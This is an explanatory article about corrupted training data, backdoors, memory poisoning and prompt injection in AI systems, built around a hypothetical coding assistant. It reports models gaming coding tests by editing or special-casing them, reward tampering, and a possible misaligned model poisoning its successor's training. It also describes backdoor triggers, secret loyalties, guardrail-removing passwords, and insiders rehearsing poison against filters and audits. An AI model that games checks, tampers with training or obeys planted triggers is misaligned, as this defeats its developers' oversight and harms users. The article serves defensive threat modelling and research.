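# Adversarial corruption of training data, learning inputs and internal state in AI safety proposals

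## What can be corrupted in an AI system, and what makes the corruption adversarial

Most AI systems in use today learn their behaviour from data rather than following rules written by programmers. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding tools, starts as a large set of numbers, which training adjusts until the model's output fits the text, examples and ratings its developers supply. After release, the system still takes in new material as it reads web pages and files, collects ratings from users and keeps notes between sessions. Corruption is any change to this material, or to the system's own memory and numbers, that makes it differ from what the designers believe it to be. The corruption is adversarial if a person or another AI system chose the change to produce a particular effect.

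Security researchers call the study of such attacks adversarial machine learning, and *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the terms the US National Institute of Standards and Technology uses for it. AI safety researchers have mostly come to the problem through reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. They ask what happens to such an agent when the reward it observes is wrong. The two fields sometimes use the same word for different things, which matters when comparing a safety proposal with a paper about attacks.

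### The life of a coding assistant

Suppose a company builds a coding assistant called Wren, which writes software and runs commands on its users' computers. Wren is first pretrained to predict the next word in a very large body of text, mostly from the public web. Anyone who can publish a page where the company's crawler (the program that collects pages) will find it can contribute to that text. Futurism reported in January 2026 on Poison Fountain, a campaign to feed crawlers corrupted text in the hope of making AI models malfunction. This is data poisoning, which Vassilev and colleagues define as an attack in which the adversary controls part of the training data.

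After pretraining, a model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, and post-training makes it a better one. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), ChatGPT's post-training includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates ideal responses written by people or existing models, and reinforcement learning, in which the developer scores the model's own responses and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Wren's developer buys some of its example conversations from an outside firm and pays people to compare answers, so an adversary could also corrupt the bought data or the human ratings. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) raises the possibility that adversaries could infiltrate such contractors, but notes that few studies have examined how feasible this is. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI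 Integrity*, point out that an insider can examine the company's data filters and write poison that passes them, whereas someone who can only publish web pages cannot control whether the poison reaches training.

When training ends, the company saves Wren's weights, the numbers learned in training, as files and copies them to the servers that run the assistant. Someone with access to those files could edit them or replace them with another model's.

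In daily use Wren takes in tool results, which include web pages returned by searches, command output and file contents. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who published an invented ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs and found leading chatbots repeating it within 24 hours. Despite the post's title, the chatbots probably found the page by live search, since a day is very little time for companies to retrain their models on it. Wren also has persistent memory, which consists of records that it writes in one session and reads in later ones. *Bad Memory* (2026) describes such records in coding agents, where they are often plain text files such as Claude Code's CLAUDE.md and Codex's AGENTS.md. Users also click thumbs up or thumbs down on Wren's answers, and the developer uses the clicks in the next round of training. Banerjee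 and Aarne suggest that attackers could draw slanted answers out of a model and then approve them, gradually shifting its behaviour without breaking into any system.

Wren's internal state is everything it computes with at a given moment: the recorded history of the session, the weights, and the activations (the numbers the model produces while it runs). Corrupt web text ends up in the weights and a corrupt tool result in the recorded history, and both affect the user through the activations.

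### Backdoors and triggers

Suppose some pages in Wren's pretraining data look like ordinary technical notes and mention in passing that folders with a certain company's name require a program from a particular address. An attacker owns that address. If Wren learns the association, it has a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Here the trigger is the company's name in the folder path.

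Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text of small models, then turned the models into command-line agents using only clean data. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts that contained the trigger. It never did so on a standard set of shell tasks without the trigger. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's machine, because the victim's own folders supply the trigger. In the glossary by Vassilev and colleagues, a backdoor trigger must be rare in the normal operating environment, so that users do not grow suspicious. That older definition fits this attack poorly, because a folder name can be rare for nearly everyone but common at the one company the attacker wants to reach.

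Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, describes the general case as a switch between two policies, which are rules that give the probability of each action. The system follows a malicious policy when *T* = 1 and a benign one when *T* = 0. *T* depends on the user's input, the surroundings, the memory and the harness, which is the software that gives the model its tools, permissions and settings. A trigger can therefore be a phrase, a date, the presence of a certain tool, or something that builds up over several turns of conversation. The implant and the trigger are also separate, so different people may supply them months apart. The implant doesn't have to be in the weights, since a note in memory can hold the same conditional rule.

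Some planted dispositions have no clearly defined trigger. A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition to serve someone's interests. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) place secret loyalties and backdoors on one spectrum, with behaviour that appears in a wider range of circumstances closer to the loyalty end. The models they trained fall in between. When the user already held suitable extreme views, the models encouraged extreme actions in favour of one politician in about 70% of test conversations, and almost never did so for other politicians.

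### Integrity, secrecy and flaws that a model has learned

Security engineers divide their aims into confidentiality, integrity and availability. For AI, Banerjee and Aarne define confidentiality as keeping weights and training data secret, availability as keeping the service running, and integrity as keeping the system free of secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise its behaviour. A thief who copies Wren's weights breaks confidentiality but leaves Wren working as before. The attacker in the experiment by Hu and colleagues corrupts a model without knowing its architecture or training recipe and without touching its weights, so securing the weights would not have hindered the attack. Secrecy can still help protect integrity indirectly. In the fictional scenario that opens *AI Integrity*, spies break into an AI company to learn how its filters work, and only then flood public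 code repositories with text that the filters let through.

Sources differ on which kinds of poisoning count as attacks on integrity. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) classifies poisoning that degrades a model's general performance as an availability attack and reserves "integrity attack" for poisoning that produces targeted behaviour, such as backdoors. Banerjee and Aarne call general degradation "model sabotage" and count it as an attack on integrity. Their usage fits the definition of integrity as being authentic and unaltered, since the attacker alters the training data in both cases. Targeted poisoning is harder for a safety proposal to address, because ordinary benchmarks tend to expose general degradation.

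If someone added a malicious command to conventional software, a reviewer could compare the new version with the old, find the changed line and read what it does. Training leaves no such line to find, because each example slightly changes a great many weights and later examples change them again. The link between a folder name and a command is therefore spread across weights that clean data also shaped. Comparing two versions of the weights shows changes nearly everywhere, as it would after training on clean data alone.

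Testing a model's behaviour can miss corruption that appears only when a trigger is present. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, against 58.3% for the clean one. Lamerton and Roger used five standard techniques to question models with a hidden loyalty to a politician. None exposed the loyalty until the questioner knew which politician the model served, even when the questioner already knew the condition that activated it. Inspecting the training data worked better. A second language model read samples of the data and picked out poisoned examples even when they were a small fraction of the whole, though its precision fell as that fraction shrank.

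Crude damage to finished weights is easier to catch. Banerjee and Aarne note that setting weights to zero or adding random noise leaves obvious signs. To detect a swapped model, they recommend checksums, which are short fingerprints computed from a file. A matching checksum shows that the file is the one the company signed, but it would not reveal a backdoor that the company had unknowingly trained into Wren.

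### Lasting corruption and passing prompts

A malicious prompt can make Wren misbehave without making any lasting change. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page. This works because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) compares this lack of a boundary to the one behind memory corruption in languages such as C, where a bug can let an attacker's input overwrite values that the program relies on.

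Injected text has to be present each time it takes effect. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) stress in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that poisoned memory needs only one successful write. The same web page can act as an injection or poison the memory, depending on whether the agent saves what it read. They describe four routes into long-term memory: the agent may obey an explicit instruction to remember something, follow a standing policy of saving whatever seems relevant, summarize a long session, or write up a finished task as a reusable procedure. Only the explicit instruction has to look like a command, so a filter that searches for commands will miss much of what enters by the other three routes.

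| Where material enters Wren | What it changes | How long the effect can last |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | Weights, through pretraining | Through clean post-training and into release |
| Bought data and paid ratings | Weights, through post-training | Until the developer retrains or restores an earlier version |
| Users' ratings | Weights, at the next update | Until the developer retrains or restores an earlier version |
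| Weights on disk | Weights, directly | Until the company restores a sound copy |
| Tool results | Recorded history | Until the session ends, unless Wren saves the text |
| Stored memories | Recorded history of each session that loads them | Until someone finds and deletes the entry |

Removing the source of a corruption does not always remove the corruption. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) warns that text a malicious add-on has written into an agent's memory files remains after the add-on is uninstalled. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) reports that, in attacks on the agents Claude Code and OpenClaw, a prompt-level defence substantially reduced the writing of malicious memories but gave limited protection once one was in place.

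### Accident, attack and the system's own incentive

An input can be false without anyone meaning harm. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and began withdrawing it three days later. The company's early assessment partly blamed a new reward signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The clicks measured something other than what the designers wanted, even though nobody had attacked the system. An attacker could use the same buttons to cause the same behaviour, but would choose inputs for their effect and could change them when the defender responds, so a defence that works against careless raters may fail against organised ones. Vassilev and colleagues exclude non-adversarial flaws from their taxonomy.

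A false reward can also come from Wren itself. Suppose that during reinforcement learning Wren earns reward when its code passes a set of tests, and that it can edit the folder containing those tests. *Truthgate* (2026) notes that a common type of benchmark scores coding agents this way, by running tests on the files the agent leaves behind. It cites results from ImpossibleBench, a set of tasks with no legitimate solution, which leading models often passed by modifying the tests or by special-casing (writing code that handles only the tested cases). Under the distinction in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), special-casing is reward gaming because it exploits a flaw in what the reward measures, while editing the tests is reward tampering because it interferes with the process that computes the reward.

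Tampering can occur without an outside party or malice. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) give two conditions for an agent to have an instrumental goal of causing an event: the agent can cause the event, and the event increases the agent's observed reward. An agent rewarded for passing tests meets both conditions if it has write access to those tests, because it can change them so that they pass.

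A single mathematical model can describe accidents, attacks and tampering alike. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, start from the Markov decision process, the standard description of an agent that moves between states and collects reward, and add a corruption function *C*:

observed reward in state *s* = *C*(*s*, true reward in state *s*)

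Where the corruption function *C* returns the true reward unchanged, the agent observes the true reward. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. In that state *C* returns the maximum, 1, whatever the true reward. The same notation covers a misspecified reward, a deceived supervisor and an agent that hijacks its own reward channel. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) extends it from rewards to any kind of feedback, including demonstrations and advice. This generality is useful because a guarantee that covers every corruption function in some class applies no matter who or what produced the function.

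The remedy, however, depends on the cause, which the function leaves out. Wren's developer can stop the tampering by moving the tests out of Wren's reach, or by changing the training objective so that editing them gains nothing. Neither step helps if a competitor has bribed a rater, because those ratings are false whatever Wren does. Vetting the raters does not stop an agent from tampering with tests in a folder it needs for legitimate work. The cause also affects how far to trust the assumptions behind a guarantee. The positive results of Everitt and colleagues in 2017 assume an upper limit on the number of corrupt states. An engineer might estimate such a limit for faulty sensors, but an attacker with more money can exceed it, and an agent that maximises observed reward is drawn to the corrupt states where that reward is highest.

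The distinction between attacker and system becomes less clear when AI models help build other AI models. Banerjee and Aarne count misaligned AI agents among the possible attackers, and give the example of a model that tampers with its successor's training to pass on its own goals. They think current models probably can't do this but may soon be able to. The tampering is an outside attack on the successor, even though the older model acts on its own incentive. A developer who has Wren prepare the training data for Wren's next version gives a possible attacker an employee's access.

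## How to write down the attacker's aims, access and budget

A filter on web text may stop a stranger who publishes poisoned pages but not an employee who edits the training set. Any claim that a defence works therefore needs a threat model, which describes who might attack and how. A usable one fits on a single sheet with six fields: the attacker's aim, point of entry, knowledge, budget (how much they can change) and number of tries, and what the defender can see and do.

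Published schemes cover parts of this sheet. The current NIST taxonomy (Vassilev and colleagues, March 2025) classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. These headings don't include a budget, a number of tries or a description of the defender. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) extracts 34 traits from each of 65 papers. It records the percentage of data poisoned, the training stage, the kind of trigger and planted behaviour, and whether the attacker trained the model or only supplied data. It also records the attack success rate, the model's ordinary performance before and after poisoning, and whether the attack survived further training, new tasks and named defences. It has no entry for the attacker's knowledge of the victim or number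 of attempts. The review excludes attacks on agents and anything that happens after training, so it doesn't cover Wren's memory or tool results.

### Aim

For generative systems such as Wren, Vassilev and colleagues distinguish four goals: disrupting the service, making the system serve the attacker's objectives, extracting private information, and enabling misuse by getting round the developer's restrictions. One backdoor could serve several of them, for instance by making Wren leak a customer's code or by switching off its refusals. Naming the goal is therefore too vague a basis for a test. Fendley and colleagues use a success function *F*, which scores each output from 0 (failure) to 1 (success):

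attack success rate = average of *F* over the triggered test inputs

In a targeted attack, *F* is 1 only when the model gives the output the attacker chose, while in an untargeted attack it is 1 for any wrong output. An aim such as slanting summaries needs a graded score. Two papers can report very different success rates for similar attacks because they use different functions, so Wren's developer should write the function down. Here *F* could be 1 whenever Wren issues a command that contacts the attacker's address.

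Banerjee and Aarne, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, distinguish sabotage, which degrades a model generally, from subversion, which makes it work for the attacker. The mildest form of subversion they describe is systematic ideological bias. Evaluators can find it by asking many politically sensitive questions, but removing it is harder, and people disagree about what counts as neutral. Basic backdoors come next, followed by sophisticated secret loyalties, where the model schemes for the attacker across many situations without needing a trigger. They judged that models at the time of writing lacked the situational awareness and agency for such loyalties. They say a basic backdoor and a sophisticated loyalty differ mainly in the model's abilities, and the poisoning method may be identical. A developer who upgrades Wren to a more capable base model should therefore revise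 the threat model even if nothing about the attacker has changed.

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough note that the research group released in January for feedback, concentrates on three attacks:

- a secret loyalty without a password, which the model pursues all the time;
- a secret loyalty that a password activates;
- a password that removes the model's safety guardrails, so that it helps with whatever instructions follow.

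The note's author expects these attacks to become potentially catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research, because a compromised model could then tamper with its successors. An insider might activate a password-triggered loyalty by placing the password in a code base or system prompt, and the model instances that read it could pass it on to others. The author is less worried about the password that removes guardrails, but it may be much harder to defend against. An insider could use it to take over the models that monitor for attacks, or to get help with planting a loyalty in a later model. Both password attacks require someone to deliver the password after release, which gives the defender a second chance to detect the attack. The permanent loyalty needs no password, but a tester could in principle see signs of it in any conversation.

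### Point of entry

Vassilev and colleagues list these attacker capabilities for generative systems: control of training data, control of the model, control of resources the model reads while running, and query access to the model. For predictive systems they add control of the training code, and they note whether the attacker can also change the labels on training examples. They describe backdoors as requiring control of both training and test data, since somebody has to put the trigger in the input. Wren's folder-name backdoor is an exception because the victim creates the folder. Fendley and colleagues allow for attacks like this, where the attacker doesn't alter the test inputs. The sheet should therefore record both who plants the behaviour and who supplies the trigger.

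Banerjee and Aarne rank poisoned pretraining or post-training data as the main point of entry. Poisoning post-training data mostly requires an insider, but they suspect that developers vet these data less carefully, which would make the attack more likely to succeed. They give direct changes to the weights a low priority because crude damage is easy to detect. That ranking should not extend to a small edit that installs one narrow behaviour, which may leave less obvious signs. They remain concerned that an attacker could replace the whole model with a poisoned one. They also consider it plausible that an attacker could plant bugs in the training infrastructure, but they leave this out of scope. Vassilev and colleagues likewise leave attacks on the surrounding computer platform to conventional security, so a developer who relies on either scheme needs a separate check for break-ins.

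Banerjee and Aarne name four kinds of potential attacker. They consider nation-states the most likely. Nation-states have large budgets and skilled teams but would face diplomatic consequences if caught. Insiders and terrorist organisations are both rated moderately likely. Among insiders, executives deserve particular scrutiny because they can often override security controls. Terrorist organisations have limited skills, which confine them to crude poisoning of public data. The fourth kind is misaligned AI agents.

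Banerjee and Aarne leave criminals out of the four categories because they expect ransomware or stolen weights to pay better. That is doubtful for a coding assistant, since a backdoor that runs a chosen command on one company's computers could give a criminal the foothold that ransomware needs. Their real-world example also fits none of the four categories. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, and that text later let users bypass the guardrails of DeepSeek R1. Labels such as "nation-state" help a developer estimate how likely an attack is and what might deter it, but to work out whether a defence would stop it, the developer needs details of the attacker's access, knowledge and budget.

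### Knowledge and the choice of trigger

Security researchers call an attacker white-box if they know the whole system, including its training data and architecture, black-box if they know little or nothing beyond what they can learn by sending queries, and grey-box if they fall in between. Vassilev and colleagues count adaptive attackers, who know which defences the developer uses, as white-box. Few real attackers know so much, but a defence that withstands a white-box attacker should also withstand a less informed one with the same access and budget. An attack that needs full knowledge, however, shows little about what an outsider could do to Wren. Fendley and colleagues note that many data-poisoning papers assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure and can rehearse the attack on it. This is realistic for a model whose training procedure is published, but an outsider attacking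 Wren would have to rehearse on a substitute model.

Knowledge also affects the choice of trigger. In a worst-case analysis, the attacker studies the defence and picks the trigger it handles worst. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) instead assumes that the attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger, and identifies this constraint as what makes defence possible. A detector that misses one possible trigger in 10,000 catches a random trigger 99.99% of the time, but it may never catch an attacker who can search for the triggers it misses. Wren's attacker falls between these cases. The trigger has to be something found on the target company's machines, but the attacker can choose between a folder name, a file header and a habit of writing comments. If the attacker can test these options against the detector first, a guarantee for random triggers is weak evidence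 of safety.

### Budget as a fraction or a number

Statisticians usually state the adversary's budget as a fraction of the data. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, define the strong contamination model as follows. Nature draws *n* samples from an unknown distribution. The adversary inspects them, removes up to *εn* of them and substitutes arbitrary points, where *ε* is between 0 and 1/2. The algorithm then receives the altered set. In Huber's older and weaker model, the samples come from a mixture

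*P* = (1 − *ε*)*X* + *εN*

where *X* is the true distribution and *N* is noise that the adversary chooses without seeing the samples. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) explains that the strong adversary has two advantages over Huber's: seeing the data before acting, and removing good points as well as adding bad ones. Someone who publishes web pages for Wren's crawler is closer to Huber's adversary. An employee who can edit the dataset is closer to the strong one, and could delete the examples that teach Wren to refuse a certain request. According to Fendley and colleagues, researchers have barely studied poisoning by deletion.

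A defender with enough data can offset the advantage an attacker gains from seeing it first. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, proved that if a procedure withstands an adversary who cannot see the sample, a simple variant withstands one who can. The variant runs the original procedure on a random part of a larger sample. The size of that larger sample may have to be a power of the original size, so the result is consistent with *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023), which reports sharp separations between the two adversaries for one statistical task. Wren's developer might be able to enlarge a web text dataset that much, but probably not a set of a few thousand ratings by paid experts.

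Collecting more data does not remove the error if the corrupted fraction, *ε*, stays fixed. Diakonikolas and Kane show why with two bell curves whose means differ by an amount proportional to *ε*. The adversary can add noise to each so that the two mixtures are identical. No algorithm can then tell which curve the data came from, even with unlimited samples, so its error must be at least proportional to *ε*. If the analyst assumes only that the data have bounded variance, the unavoidable error grows with √*ε*, which is larger than *ε* for small fractions. Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic (2025), in *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, reached a bound of the same form for an agent whose environment reacts to its behaviour and whose developer repeatedly retrains it. Under Huber's model, their method converges to an approximately stable policy with an error linear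 in √*ε*. Reducing the corrupted share a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%, would therefore make that error only ten times smaller.

Researchers who poison language models increasingly measure the attacker's budget in documents rather than as a share of the training data, because in one set of pretraining experiments about 250 documents were enough to poison models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Banerjee and Aarne take these documents to average 1,150 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), or about 287,000 tokens in total. Suppose a threat model sets the attacker's budget at 0.001% of the training text. If a model with 600 million parameters is trained on 20 tokens per parameter, or 12 billion tokens, the attacker controls about 104 documents, fewer than the 250 needed. If a model is trained on 100 trillion tokens, the attacker controls about 870,000 documents. That is over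 3,000 times as many as needed if 250 still suffice at that scale, which the experiments did not test.

Guarantees from robust statistics do not rule out backdoors, because they cover quantities estimated from the whole dataset, such as a mean, while a backdoor changes the model's behavior on a small set of inputs. If a company's name almost never appears in clean text, nearly all the examples that mention it may be poisoned. The corrupted fraction of those examples is then far above 1/2, the limit of the contamination model, even though the corrupted fraction of the whole dataset is negligible.

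The poisoned fraction still helps estimate how hard the defender will have to search. When Lamerton and Roger diluted their poisoned fine-tuning data from 12.5% to 3.125%, they kept the number of times the model saw a poisoned example at roughly 48,000. The hidden loyalty appeared in 61.5% of test conversations at the higher fraction and 55.5% at the lower, a difference within sampling noise. But among the examples that the data monitor rated most suspicious, the poisoned share fell from five of seven to one of three. These counts are tiny, but we would expect the share to fall when the same amount of poison is mixed into more clean data.

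The sheet should therefore give both the number of poisoned items and their fraction of the data, along with what limits the attacker. A number suits web pages, because the attacker pays for each page whatever the size of the corpus. If the attacker has bribed one rater in twenty, a fraction is better, because that rater's share of the ratings stays the same as the company collects more. Filters increase the amount an attacker has to publish. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that one removing 99.9% of poisoned text increases it a thousandfold, to about 250,000 documents. That is still only 0.00029% of the text in a corpus of 100 trillion tokens.

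### Number of tries

An attack that rarely works can still succeed if it gets enough chances. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

At *p* = 1%, 500 sessions give the attacker a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. A company with a hundred engineers could reach 500 Wren sessions within days. The same formula applies to the auditor. Lamerton and Roger collected 30 answers for each combination of model, questioning technique and level of auditor knowledge. A behaviour that appears in 1% of answers would not appear in any of the 30 about 74% of the time, so finding nothing in a test of that size rules out only fairly common behaviour.

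Attackers may also use their tries to rehearse against a defence before the real attack and keep whatever gets through, so it is a mistake to test the defence only against attacks that predate it. Forethought proposes an exercise in which the defending team fixes its methods and the attacking team then receives more abilities until it wins. These abilities are inserting large amounts of poison at any point in training, iterating against the fixed defences, and inspecting the model's internals midway through training. The attackers then keep their winning strategy fixed while the defenders improve. The company can decide what to protect by looking at which ability let the attackers win. If they won only after practising against the data filter, for example, the company should restrict who knows how the filter works.

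### What the defender can see and do

Lamerton and Roger's auditors found nothing until they knew which politician the model served. Even then, the best of the five techniques worked in only 17% of answers, and none worked in more than 3.3% on the models trained with diluted poisoned data.

An automated auditor that was told both the politician and the condition that activates the loyalty drew out the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations with the three main models. But one model without the loyalty training gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations, so even a fully informed auditor needs a clean model for comparison. Trying every pair of person and condition from a list of 1,000 people and 100 conditions would take two million automated audits, at 20 per pair.

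Some defences assume that the defender already has examples of the trigger. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) states this assumption and separates two questions: whether a defender can obtain representative examples, and whether reconstructing the trigger from them is computationally harder than planting it. Its results address only the second question. In practice, the examples come from red teaming (staged attacks by testers) or from investigations after an incident, and an attacker can make them scarce by choosing a rare or disguised trigger. Access to the model's weights does not provide them. For Wren, such a defence becomes usable once a tester has guessed the right company name or somebody has noticed the attack, so it does not protect against triggers nobody has found.

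Forethought sets out three sets of assumptions about the defender. In Plan A, the AI company prevents anyone from swapping a widely deployed model or its prompt, audits the trained model, and keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data. Plan B drops the record of training data, and Plan C keeps only the audits. The author suspected in January 2026 that Plan C described the leading companies.

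Plan C has the highest risk, but the author would give it only 5% of additional research effort, with 55% going to Plan B and 40% to Plan A. No machine learning technique stops someone from replacing the model after the audit, so the remedy for Plan C is ordinary security. The author thinks Plan A is the more likely situation by the time the danger is catastrophic, because capable AI could speed up the engineering it needs. Plan B still gets more effort because companies would probably be relying on it if superhuman AI arrived within a few years, and because its defenders are weaker. The split is one researcher's judgement about where new techniques would help, and a company deciding what to fix first could reasonably reverse the order and start by preventing model replacement.

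Research under Plan B may also give the defender advantages, such as more computation, the last move, or the right to test for the specific hidden goal. This is a legitimate way to find out what a successful defence would need. A company that adopts the resulting defence needs the same advantages in practice, and it loses the last move if an insider acts after the final audit.

### The sheet for Wren

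Suppose Wren's developer first considers an outsider as the attacker, then an employee who prepares post-training data. The entries below are assumptions for the example.

| Field | Outsider who publishes web pages | Employee who prepares post-training data |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Wren runs the attacker's command in one company's folders | The same |
| Point of entry | Pretraining text; the victim's folder supplies the trigger | Example conversations; the victim's folder supplies the trigger |
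| Knowledge | Published research only | The data filter, training recipe and audit questions |
| Budget | 50,000 pages, of which the filter passes one in a thousand | 300 examples, chosen because the filter passes them |
| Tries | One per training run, with results visible after release | Many, on private copies of the model |
| Defender | Sees the data and weights, does not know the trigger, audits last | The same, except that the employee can act after the audit |

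The developer concludes that the filter is good enough against the outsider, because only about 50 poisoned pages would get through, well below the 250 that worked in the published experiments. That conclusion doesn't hold for the employee, who can discard every example the filter catches and submit the rest. The developer also can't safely rely on the 250 figure in this case, because it comes from pretraining and the employee's examples enter at a later stage.

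The developer also trusted the audit because an outsider could not prepare for it. But the employee can train a private copy of Wren, run the audit questions on it and revise the poison until the copy passes. Checksums protect the audited file only if the employee cannot approve a replacement alone. Banerjee and Aarne recommend requiring several people to authorise changes to datasets and deployments. If one person can also rewrite the record of training data, a company that believes it is following Plan A is in fact on Plan B.

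Other conclusions still hold after the change. If the harness blocks Wren from contacting unapproved addresses, the command fails no matter which attacker planted it, as long as the employee cannot edit the list of approved addresses.

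## How to test exposure to poisoned pretraining data

Before relying on a published figure for how many poisoned pages an attack needs, a developer has to know what the experimenters planted, what training came afterwards and how they counted a success. Wren's developer judged the web filter good enough because only about 50 poisoned pages would get through it, and published experiments had needed 250. But those experiments planted something much simpler than what the attacker on the developer's sheet wants, which is for Wren to run a command.

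### What to compare

In the basic test, the tester trains two models from scratch on the same text, with poison added to one model's data, and then gives both the same clean post-training. The tester runs the same prompts on each model with and without the trigger. The poisoned model's responses to triggered prompts show whether the attack works, and its responses to untriggered prompts show whether ordinary use would reveal it. The clean model shows how much of the effect comes from the trigger string alone, since an odd string can disrupt a model that has never seen it. Testing near misses, such as a similar string or another company's name, also helps show how narrow the trigger is.

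A cheaper method is to fine-tune a finished model on poisoned examples and use it as a stand-in for a model pretrained on poisoned data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained their models from scratch because they expected the two kinds of model to behave differently. Fine-tuning gives concentrated poison to a model that has already learned nearly everything else, whereas poisoned web pages turn up throughout pretraining, with clean text before and after them.

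The two models must also match in size, amount of text and stage of training. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared matched pairs to see how far corrupted text degrades a model in general. They used perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text:

Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of the clean model) − 1

Δ was roughly proportional to *ε*^*a*, where *ε* is the poisoned share of the text and *a* is not a whole number. Under standard smooth models of learning, *a* would equal 2, so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. Under the paper's proposed mechanism, *a* is below 2, and small amounts of poison do more harm than those models predict. The fitted curve also shifted with model size and over the course of training, so a comparison between models not matched on both would mean little.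 The researchers planted no backdoors, so these results don't predict whether one would take hold.

Testing a model only at the end of pretraining can give badly misleading results. In an experiment by Hu and colleagues, three 4-billion-parameter models with the same kind of poison gave the attacker's command on 1.3% to 85.0% of triggered prompts at that stage. After clean supervised fine-tuning, the range was 83.8% to 97.7%. The unfinished models had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands. Other backdoors fade during post-training, so the finished model is the one to test.

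Those three models differed in their seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. Seeds mattered even more at 1.7 billion parameters, where the final success rates ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. A team that did only one run might have published either figure. *TARE* (2026), a paper on measuring the downsides of backdoor defences, therefore counts a complete re-run of the poisoning and training as one replicate, so even 32,000 answers from a single model count as one. The paper also compares two clean models that differ only in seed, to see how much the measurement varies without poison.

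Pretraining one 4-billion-parameter model took Hu and colleagues four and a half days on 16 high-end processors, and Wren's developer can hardly train Wren twice to find out how exposed it is. As a partial substitute for replicate runs, Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could put their own harmless backdoors into large pretraining runs, at several poisoning rates, and see which ones remain at the end. For comparison, the developer could test the same model on triggers it invented but never planted.

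### Gibberish from 250 documents

The figure of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, in which Alexandra Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The training sets therefore ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each set, and trained three models with different random seeds for every combination.

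The planted behaviour was to produce meaningless text after a trigger phrase. Anthropic, which took part in the study, explains that this can be measured directly on a pretrained model, whereas a backdoor such as one that produces vulnerable code needs further training before it can be tested reliably. The researchers had the models continue 300 clean excerpts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the results. Text was already visibly degraded when perplexity rose by 50.

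The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, models of every size ended training with a rise of more than 200. The 13-billion-parameter models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest ones, but the extra clean text didn't protect them. If anything, the smallest model was the least affected, finishing at about 240 while the others finished at roughly twice that. With 500 documents, the results for the four sizes were hard to tell apart.

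The runs with half and double the usual text help separate the effect of more data from that of a larger model. For a given model size, the gibberish appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents regardless of the amount of clean text. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. With the standard amount of training text, this was 0.0035% of the total for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

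The study lists no models trained without poisoned data, and its controls are the poisoned models' answers when the trigger is absent. The runs with 100 poisoned documents partly make up for the lack of unpoisoned models, because the trigger appeared in those runs' training data and the models still did not develop the response.

Souly and colleagues also resumed training the existing model Pythia from a point halfway through, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The researchers then taught the model to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training, and the backdoor almost disappeared. This is a reasonable stand-in for training against harmful answers, which every developer knows to expect,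 but a poor one for how Wren's developer could counter a command tied to one company's name, because nobody would think to write the counterexamples.

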